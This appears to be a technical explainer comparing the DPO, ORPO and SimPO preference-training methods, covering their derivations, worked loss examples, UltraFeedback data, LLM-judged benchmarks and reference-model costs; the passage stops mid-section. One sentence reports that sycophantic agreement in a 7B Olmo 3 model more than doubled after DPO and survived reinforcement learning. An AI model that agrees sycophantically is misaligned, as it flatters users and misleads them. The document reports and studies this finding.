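# DPO, ORPO and SimPO compared: reference models, length and margin settings, and sensitivity to rejected responses

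## Preference pairs, log-probabilities and the benchmarks used

Direct preference optimization (DPO), odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and simple preference optimization (SimPO) are methods for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. The older approach trains a second model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model on those scores. DPO, ORPO and SimPO skip both steps and train the language model directly on the pairs. They differ in whether they need a frozen copy of the starting model, how they treat response length, which settings the user has to choose, and how strongly they lower the probability of the worse response.

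DPO, ORPO and SimPO are methods for post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Pretraining trains a network only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). As *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, the resulting base model continues a prompt instead of answering it. To make it answer, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses and so raises the probability of those responses.

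However, nothing in the SFT loss directly lowers the probability of a bad response. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the better responses in a dialogue dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the better and worse responses. Both rose together, and the worse response sometimes ended up more probable than the better one.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. For the prompt "How long do I boil an egg for a runny yolk?", one response might be "About six minutes once the water boils, then cool it under the tap." Another might be "Boiling times vary. Eggs are a good source of protein and a popular breakfast." An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, marks the first as better. The first is then called the chosen response, $y_w$ (w for winning), and the second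 the rejected response, $y_l$. Together with the prompt $x$, they form one training example. The rejected response here is fluent and true but doesn't answer the question. The training example doesn't record that reason, or how much better the chosen response is.

### Scoring a response by its probability

The model in training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta$. It produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one gives something tiny, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

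$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Adding up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens gives its summed log-probability. This sum is never above zero, and each further token can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so long responses usually have lower sums than short ones. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens $|y|$ gives the average log-probability.

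Whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged over tokens can change which response ranks higher. Suppose a policy gives each token of a 10-token response a probability of 0.5, and each token of a 40-token response a probability of 0.6. The sums are about −6.9 and −20.4, which favors the short response, but the averages are about −0.69 and −0.51, which favors the long one. DPO uses sums, while SimPO and ORPO use averages. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, note that averages were already common for ranking candidates in beam search (a way of generating text that keeps several drafts in progress) and for scoring multiple-choice answers.

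### From rewards to preferences

A reward is a number that stands for the quality of a response to a prompt. Annotators give comparisons, not numbers, so the field needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

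The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict exactly what rewards of 103 and 101 predict, because anything added equally to both sides cancels. (DPO's derivation depends on that cancellation.)

Fitting rewards to labelled pairs means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is about 2.13 when the rejected response leads by 2, 0.69 when the two tie, and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2. The slope also flattens as the chosen response's lead grows, so pairs in the wrong order affect the model most. DPO, ORPO and SimPO all use this $-\log\sigma$ form but differ in the expression inside the brackets.

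The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient simplification, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two ways real preferences violate it. First, people's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of rewards can reproduce. Second, when a dataset pools annotators with different tastes, its pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to recover the separate tastes.

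The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, used throughout the literature, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its starting point, which is usually the checkpoint that SFT produced. It can be estimated by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-probability of each under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. If only two responses were possible and the reference model gave each a 50% chance, a policy with a 90/10 split would have a KL divergence of 0.37 from it. Identical models have a divergence of zero. KL divergence isn't a true distance, since swapping the two models can change the value.

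Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, combines these pieces. It fits a reward model $r$ to the pairs and then searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that drifts far enough collects scores that mean nothing. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

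### How the three methods arose, and where they stand now

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023. They started from the RLHF objective above, whose optimal policy has an exact formula. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop that repeatedly samples from the policy. It trains with a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, but still requires the reference model and, normally, an SFT stage beforehand.

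ORPO followed in March 2024, from a group at the Korean institute KAIST. It removed both the reference model and the separate SFT stage by adding a preference term to the SFT loss and training on both at once. SimPO, from the University of Virginia and Princeton in May 2024, also removed the reference model but still starts from a fine-tuned model. It replaced DPO's score with an average log-probability and added a margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

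Developers have since returned to using much more reinforcement learning. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), open recipes in 2024 settled on SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. In 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, large-scale reinforcement learning became the main part of post-training. By 2026, some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

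Here, DPO is mostly a middle stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its developers found that controlling the length of responses in the preference data lowered benchmark scores straight after DPO but gave a better model after reinforcement learning, so they were in effect choosing a DPO setting for its later results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 preference data contains 260,000 pairs. It also reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not remove it.

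*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, leaves out DPO and uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, so that the training signal acts on the policy's own current responses rather than on a fixed dataset.

SimPO has recently been used for a narrower purpose than general chat training. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the SimPO loss to stretches of a reasoning model's working, preferring continuations that stay with a promising idea over ones that abandon it. Across four models, the average number of tokens fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose slightly. Neither Olmo 3 nor the earlier open recipe Tülu 3 uses ORPO or SimPO for its preference stage. So the comparison of the three methods matters most to people who train small and mid-sized open models, or who need a stage that takes little compute before reinforcement learning.

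### UltraFeedback, the usual training data

Most published comparisons train on *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) or a dataset derived from it. UltraFeedback contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, each wrote a response. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

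For preference training, researchers usually reduce the four scored responses to one chosen and one rejected. These pairs are off-policy, meaning the responses come from models other than the one being trained. Meng and colleagues also built a version closer to on-policy. They kept the UltraFeedback prompts, sampled five new responses to each from the model they were about to train, scored them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and used the best and worst as the pair. Two models described as trained on UltraFeedback may therefore have been trained on quite different responses.

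The labels are also noisy. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five open preference datasets, one of which is also called ORPO, against an independent reward model. In UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is presumably the reward model's error, but many pairs must be nearly tied or labelled the wrong way round.

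### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in the comparisons. The settings for the first three are those that Meng and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Questions | Compared with | Who or what grades | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo's responses | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts | GPT-4-0314's responses | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
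| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Nothing | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | 1 to 10 |
| GSM8K | About 1,000 test problems | The correct number | A simple check | Share correct |

The first three use a language model as judge. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) supported this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. To test whether the judges favored longer answers, they took answers containing lists and added reworded copies of those lists. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

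Even with the better judge, response length still had a large effect on AlpacaEval results. The raw win rate is the average probability, over the 805 instructions, that the judge prefers the tested model's response to the baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model with itself, changing only how detailed it was told to be. Its raw win rate against its normal responses was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

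Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two responses, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate had the lengths been equal. The same trick moved this length-controlled win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction deals only with length, so a judge's bias towards lists or a confident tone still affects the score.

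Arena-Hard is designed to have harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena and grouped them by topic. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate the prompts on qualities such as specificity and complexity, then sampled 500, many of them technical, from the highest-rated groups. The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, which offsets the position bias. Meng and colleagues report the Arena-Hard win rate without a length correction.

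MT-Bench is the least able of the three benchmarks to tell models apart. It has ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, and the judge grades each answer on its own. Li and colleagues measured how often each benchmark separated pairs of models with non-overlapping confidence intervals, using 20 leading models. Arena-Hard separated 87% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83%, and MT-Bench 23%. Those 20 models came from different developers and varied widely in strength. Copies of one model trained with DPO, ORPO and SimPO will often score closer together, so small gaps between them on MT-Bench are weak evidence of a real difference.

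GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 or its successor also grades the chat benchmarks. A method that closely fits GPT-4's preferences will therefore do well on both, even where people's preferences differ from GPT-4's.

GSM8K is scored without a judge, by checking only whether the final number is right, so the style and length of the working don't matter. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so each person gets 6. GSM8K is useful for detecting damage from preference training, which can make a model's chat answers more pleasing to a judge while its arithmetic gets worse.

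## How DPO, ORPO and SimPO turn a preference pair into a loss

DPO, ORPO and SimPO each apply $-\log\sigma$ to an expression based on the difference between a score for the chosen response and a score for the rejected one. They differ mainly in how they compute the score. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) contrasts DPO, which measures the difference relative to a reference model, with SimPO, which uses only the policy's average log-probabilities.

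An invented pair makes the differences concrete. The chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one.

| | Tokens | Summed log-probability, policy | Summed log-probability, reference model | Average log-probability, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 100 | −80 | −85 | −0.8 |
| Rejected response | 50 | −50 | −48 | −1.0 |

If the policy began as a copy of the reference model, training has so far raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected response's by 2.

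### DPO: from the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt $x$, with the KL divergence written out, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues first solve this with no neural network involved, so $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over responses. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

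$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for each response, scaled up or down according to the reward. These rescaled numbers don't add up to 1, so they don't yet form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

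The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi^*$, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a 50% probability. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives 1.359 for A and 0.5 for B. These total 1.859, so the optimal policy gives A a probability of 1.359/1.859, or 73%. With β = 0.5, that rises to 88% because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is smaller.

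Earlier researchers had already derived this formula, but it is hard to use directly. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ responses of 50 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Instead of computing the best policy for a given reward, they took logarithms and solved for the reward that would make a given policy the best one:

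$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the two-response example with β = 1, the log-ratio term is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Adding the $\log Z$ term, which is 0.62 for both, gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

The $\log Z$ term is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. With $\rho^*(y)$ as shorthand for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, this leaves

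$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho^*(y_w) - \beta\log\rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

Unlike $Z(x)$, the probabilities in these ratios take a language model only one pass over the text to compute. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the parameters that make the annotators' choices most likely. For one pair, this gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

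The score $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is DPO's implicit reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO therefore still has a kind of reward model, which can pick up any biases in the preference data.

For the example pair with β = 0.1, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.1 × (−80 + 85) = 0.5, and the rejected response has 0.1 × (−50 + 48) = −0.2. The gap of 0.7 gives a 67% predicted chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response, and a loss of 0.403.

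### What the DPO derivation guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, leaving out the $\log Z$ term doesn't limit the rewards that DPO can represent. Reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a valid policy $\pi$. In the two-response example, rewards of 1 and 0 belong to the same family as 0.38 and −0.62, and DPO uses the second pair. The $\log Z$ term also cancels for rankings of more than two responses.

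The DPO paper tested whether its loss optimises the RLHF objective on a task where the true reward was known. GPT-2-large completed movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the pairs and scored the results. Across 22 training runs with several methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It did better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that the derivation holds in training, though only for a small model and a very simple reward.

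The guarantee is also limited because, as Raheja and Pochhi stress, DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. PPO penalizes distance from the reference model throughout training, on responses the current policy has just generated. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair, so drift on other responses doesn't directly affect the loss. For the same reason, they report, methods that train on a fixed dataset can reach the optimum only if the dataset covers the responses of every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses.

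Most datasets label each pair only once, so the DPO loss treats the chosen response as preferred 100% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 100% requires an infinite reward gap. The loss therefore keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, avoids this by using a squared loss with a finite target gap. DPO has no such target, so in practice the learning rate and the number of training steps also limit how far the policy moves.

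### ORPO: an odds ratio added to the SFT loss

ORPO's score doesn't follow from a reinforcement learning objective in the way DPO's does, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They justify including ORPO by its results. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO by adding a penalty on rejected responses to the SFT loss. They modelled the penalty on unlikelihood training, an earlier technique that discourages repetition by penalising a language model for giving high probability to tokens it has just used.

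The ORPO score starts from the average log-probability, which the exponential function converts back to a number between 0 and 1:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or roughly the probability of a typical token. In the example pair it is $e^{-0.8}$ = 0.449 for the chosen response and $e^{-1}$ = 0.368 for the rejected one. ORPO then converts $P$ into odds:

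$$\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

An event with a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3, because it is three times as likely to happen as not. The odds in the example are 0.816 for the chosen response and 0.582 for the rejected one.

Hong and colleagues interpret the odds as how many times likelier the model is to produce a response than not. This is only loosely correct because, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, a length-normalised $P$ is no longer strictly a probability. The actual probability of the chosen response is $e^{-80}$, or about 2 in $10^{35}$. Subtracting a number that small from 1 leaves practically 1, so the odds almost equal the probability. Odds differ noticeably from probabilities in ORPO only because ORPO averages over tokens first.

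The full loss applies the log-sigmoid to the log of the odds ratio, multiplies the result by λ, and adds it to the SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\; -\; \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, the odds ratio is 1.40 and its logarithm is 0.338. The preference term is 0.538, or 0.054 after multiplying by λ = 0.1. Adding the SFT term of 0.8 gives a total loss of 0.854, about 94% of which comes from the SFT term.

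### Why odds and not a plain probability ratio

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio over the simpler probability ratio $P_\theta(y_w\mid x)/P_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which they argue would push the rejected response down too far. To compare the two, they drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and computed both log ratios for each pair. They multiplied the log probability ratio by a β of 0.2 or 1, as DPO-style methods do. The log odds ratios were spread over a wider range. The same two probabilities therefore tend to produce a larger gap when expressed as odds, so training can reach a low loss without driving the probabilities as far apart.

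For instance, suppose the chosen response has $P$ = 0.5 and the gap inside the sigmoid has to reach 2. With an odds ratio, the rejected response's $P$ has to fall to 0.12. With a probability ratio, it has to fall to 0.07 if β = 1 and to about 0.00002 if β = 0.2. Hong and colleagues consider such strong suppression especially risky in ORPO, because ORPO trains a base model that hasn't yet adapted to the kind of text in the dataset. Rejected responses are mostly fluent, relevant text, and suppressing their tokens too strongly could make the model's output degenerate.

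They also trained models on UltraFeedback with each ratio, keeping all other settings the same. With the probability ratio, the log-probabilities of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, or a typical token probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, that happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The experiment supports the claim about suppression, but it measured log-probabilities, not the quality of the resulting text.

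Hong and colleagues' argument also depends on the choice of β. With β = 2, a probability ratio reaches the same gap of 2 when the rejected response's $P$ is 0.18, so $P$ doesn't have to fall as far as the 0.12 that odds require. Their argument therefore applies to a probability ratio with a small multiplier, but not to probability ratios in general. SimPO uses a ratio of averaged probabilities with a larger multiplier.

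Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, make the connection exact. They show that when the chosen response has the higher average log-probability and the two averages are close, ORPO's preference term is nearly the same as

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{1-P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big[\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]\right)$$

Since $\log P_\theta$ is the average log-probability, this loss is length-normalised. It uses no reference model, and its multiplier varies from pair to pair. In the example, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.368) = 1.58 and the averages differ by 0.2, so the approximate gap is 0.316, compared with the exact 0.338. On this pair, ORPO's preference term behaves much like SimPO with β set to about 1.6 and no margin.

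### Whether ORPO needs its SFT term

The SFT term is what lets ORPO start from a base model, since it teaches the model to answer while the preference term separates good answers from bad ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues question whether it belongs in the loss. They expand the preference term into three parts:

$$-\log P_\theta(y_w) - \log\big(1-P_\theta(y_l)\big) + \log\Big(P_\theta(y_w)\big(1-P_\theta(y_l)\big)+P_\theta(y_l)\big(1-P_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

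The term $-\log P_\theta(y_w)$, written without the prompt to save space, is the SFT loss, so they suspected that adding it again was redundant.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't settle the question, because the other parts of the preference term can offset the SFT part. The preference term as a whole depends only on the ratio of the two odds, so if both odds halve, it stays the same while the SFT loss goes up. Only the explicit SFT term makes the loss depend on the absolute probability of the chosen response.

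Their experiment is more informative. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO as published, starting from the base model, scored 14.8%. A separate SFT stage followed by the preference term alone scored 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. An SFT stage followed by the full ORPO loss, which includes an SFT term, scored only 13.4%. In this setup, ORPO did best when SFT and preference training were separated, although combining them was supposed to make the method simpler. Meng and colleagues also found that ORPO worked better from an SFT model than from a base model, and they used SFT models for ORPO in their comparisons.

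The separate SFT stage does not need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated it with between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 training conversations. With 10% of the data, the preference methods they tested generally reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full dataset. With 1% to 5%, DPO did better than ORPO and SimPO.

### SimPO: an average log-probability and a margin

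Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to fix what they saw as a mismatch between how DPO scores responses and how the trained model generates them. DPO's score measures how much the policy's probability for a response has changed relative to the reference model, but the policy generates answers using only its own probabilities. A response can gain a lot of probability in training and still be less probable than its rival. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs where the chosen response had the higher DPO score, the trained policy gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability.

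*ξ-DPO* (2026) notes that deleting the reference model from the DPO formula and keeping the rest creates an imbalance between the chosen and rejected responses. In the example pair, with β = 0.1, the gap becomes 0.1 × (−80 + 50) = −3, and the loss rises from 0.403 to 3.05. The policy gives the chosen response's tokens a higher average log-probability, but there are twice as many of them, so its summed log-probability is lower. To close the gap, training would have to inflate the probability of the longer response, and Meng and colleagues warn that this can make the model's output degenerate.

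SimPO therefore divides by length. Its score is β times the average log-probability, and its loss subtracts a target margin γ from the gap. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\gamma\big)$$

With β = 2, the scores in the example are −1.6 and −2.0, a gap of 0.4. Subtracting γ = 1 leaves −0.6, and the loss is 1.037.

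The margin comes from research on classifiers, where a larger gap between classes often helps a model generalise to new data. In the literature on the Bradley-Terry model, it is called home advantage. The rejected response acts as the home team with a head start of γ, so a chosen response that leads by exactly γ gives the same loss as a tie would without the margin. The loss continues to fall once the gap exceeds γ.

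Dividing γ by β gives the target margin in average log-probability. Here it is 0.5, so a typical token of the chosen response should be about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. In the example it is only 1.22 times as probable. The policy already ranks the pair correctly, but SimPO still trains it to widen the gap.

SimPO has no reference model, but Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest reading it as if it had a uniform one, which gives every token the same probability. This reading works because SimPO normalises by length. A uniform model gives every response the same average log-probability, so the reference terms cancel. Summed log-probabilities would depend on length, so the terms would not cancel for responses of different lengths. Zhao and colleagues propose instead that γ acts as a reference model. Neither reading gives SimPO DPO's theoretical basis, because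 the RLHF objective leads to summed log-probabilities, not averages.

### Why loss values from different methods can't be compared

The table below lists the numbers for the example pair. The last row shows what each method's loss would have been before training if it had started from the reference model.

| | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | β = 0.1 | λ = 0.1 | β = 2, γ = 1 |
| Score of the chosen response | 0.5 | −0.203 | −1.6 |
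| Score of the rejected response | −0.2 | −0.541 | −2.0 |
| Gap | 0.7 | 0.338 | 0.4 |
| Value inside the sigmoid | 0.7 | 0.338 | −0.6 |
| Loss | 0.403 | 0.854 | 1.037 |
| Loss before training | 0.693 | 0.910 | 1.157 |

All three columns use the same policy and pair, so DPO's lower loss doesn't mean it has learned the preference better. The losses measure different things on different scales. SimPO's is high mostly because of the margin, and setting γ to 0 would cut it to 0.513 without changing the model. ORPO's consists mostly of the SFT term, which would remain large even if the model ranked every pair perfectly. The scale also depends on the settings within each method. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair would be 0.659. A falling loss shows progress within a training run, but comparing methods requires a common measure, such as a benchmark score.

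DPO and SimPO can reach a low loss while the chosen response becomes less probable, whereas ORPO has an SFT term that works against this. If the policy's summed log-probability for each response fell by 10, the DPO loss would stay at 0.403. If each average log-probability fell by 0.1, the SimPO loss would stay at 1.037, but the ORPO loss would rise from 0.854 to 0.955, almost entirely because of the SFT term.

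Zhao and colleagues sort DPO and its variants by seven components, including length normalisation, the margin, the reference model and the SFT loss. The table below compares DPO, ORPO and SimPO on these four components, whether they need a separate SFT stage, and the settings in each loss.

| | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model needed | Yes | No | No |
| Separate SFT stage | Yes | Optional, but improved results in two studies | Yes |
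| Length normalisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Target margin | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperparameters in the loss | β | λ | β and γ |
| Explicit SFT term | No | Yes | No |

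## The reference model: what it costs, what it does and what replaces it

DPO's loss uses the reference model's log-probabilities for both responses in a pair. Most training code computes them by keeping a frozen copy of the starting model in GPU memory and running every pair through it.

### Time and memory

A forward pass runs a text through a network to compute its probabilities. Hong and colleagues count four forward passes per pair for DPO, since both responses go through both the policy and the reference model, and two for ORPO, which has no reference model. Training time falls by less than half because the policy also needs backward passes, which calculate how to change its weights and take about twice as much compute as forward passes. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, DPO uses 2 units on the reference model, 2 on the policy's forward passes and 4 on its backward passes.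 Removing the reference model cuts the total from 8 units to 6, or by 25%. Meng and colleagues measured a similar saving when training Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, where SimPO took about 20% less time than a standard DPO implementation.

SimPO also used about 10% less peak memory per GPU. DPO needs double the memory only for model weights, although *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives that figure for its whole memory requirement. For the policy, a common training setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter, most of it gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The frozen reference model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, so removing it saves 2 bytes out of 18, or 11%. Still, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter reference model take up 140 GB, more than one H100 can hold.

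DPO can avoid keeping the reference model in memory during training. The reference model never changes and the dataset is fixed, so the reference log-probability of each response is a constant. A script can load the reference model, score every response once, save the two log-probabilities for each pair, and unload the model before training starts. For the roughly 64,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, the saved numbers take up about half a megabyte. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would match SimPO's memory use if its code separated the reference passes from training, but they say this isn't standard practice.

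Precomputing the reference model's scores saves more memory than time. The reference model still has to score every response once, so precomputing reduces computation only if training makes more than one pass over the data. With three passes, for example, the reference model scores each response once instead of three times. Precomputing doesn't work if training generates new responses, and it loses its advantage if the reference model changes often.

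### A separate margin for each pair

The cost of the reference model is therefore a fairly weak reason to drop it, and its effect on learning matters more. Meng and colleagues show this effect by rearranging the DPO loss so that all the reference terms stand together. If $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's summed log-probability for the chosen response minus its sum for the rejected one, the loss for one pair becomes

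$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

This has the same form as SimPO's loss, with $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ in the place of γ. But γ is one number that the user picks for the whole dataset, while $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ differs from pair to pair and can be negative. In the worked pair, with β = 0.1, $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1 × (−85 + 48) = −3.7. The policy's own term, $\beta\Delta_\theta$, is 0.1 × (−80 + 50) = −3.0. Subtracting −3.7 from −3.0 leaves 0.7, the same gap as before. The policy still gives the chosen response a much lower summed log-probability, partly because it is twice as long, but DPO counts the pair as correctly ordered because the reference model had it further behind. (In this way, the reference model also partly corrects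 for length.)

If DPO already has a margin for each pair, adding a constant one should do little. Meng and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B in two setups. In the Base setup, they fine-tuned the pretrained model and then used the original UltraFeedback pairs. In the Instruct setup, they started from the developer's released chat model and used pairs of its own responses. Adding a constant margin changed DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 15.2% in Base and from 26.8% to 23.0% in Instruct.

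The margin affects training through the weight of each pair. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that every DPO update pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one, and that the reference model changes only how hard it pushes. The push is proportional to

$$\lambda_{\text{pair}} = \sigma\big(\gamma_{\text{ref}} - \beta\Delta_\theta\big)$$

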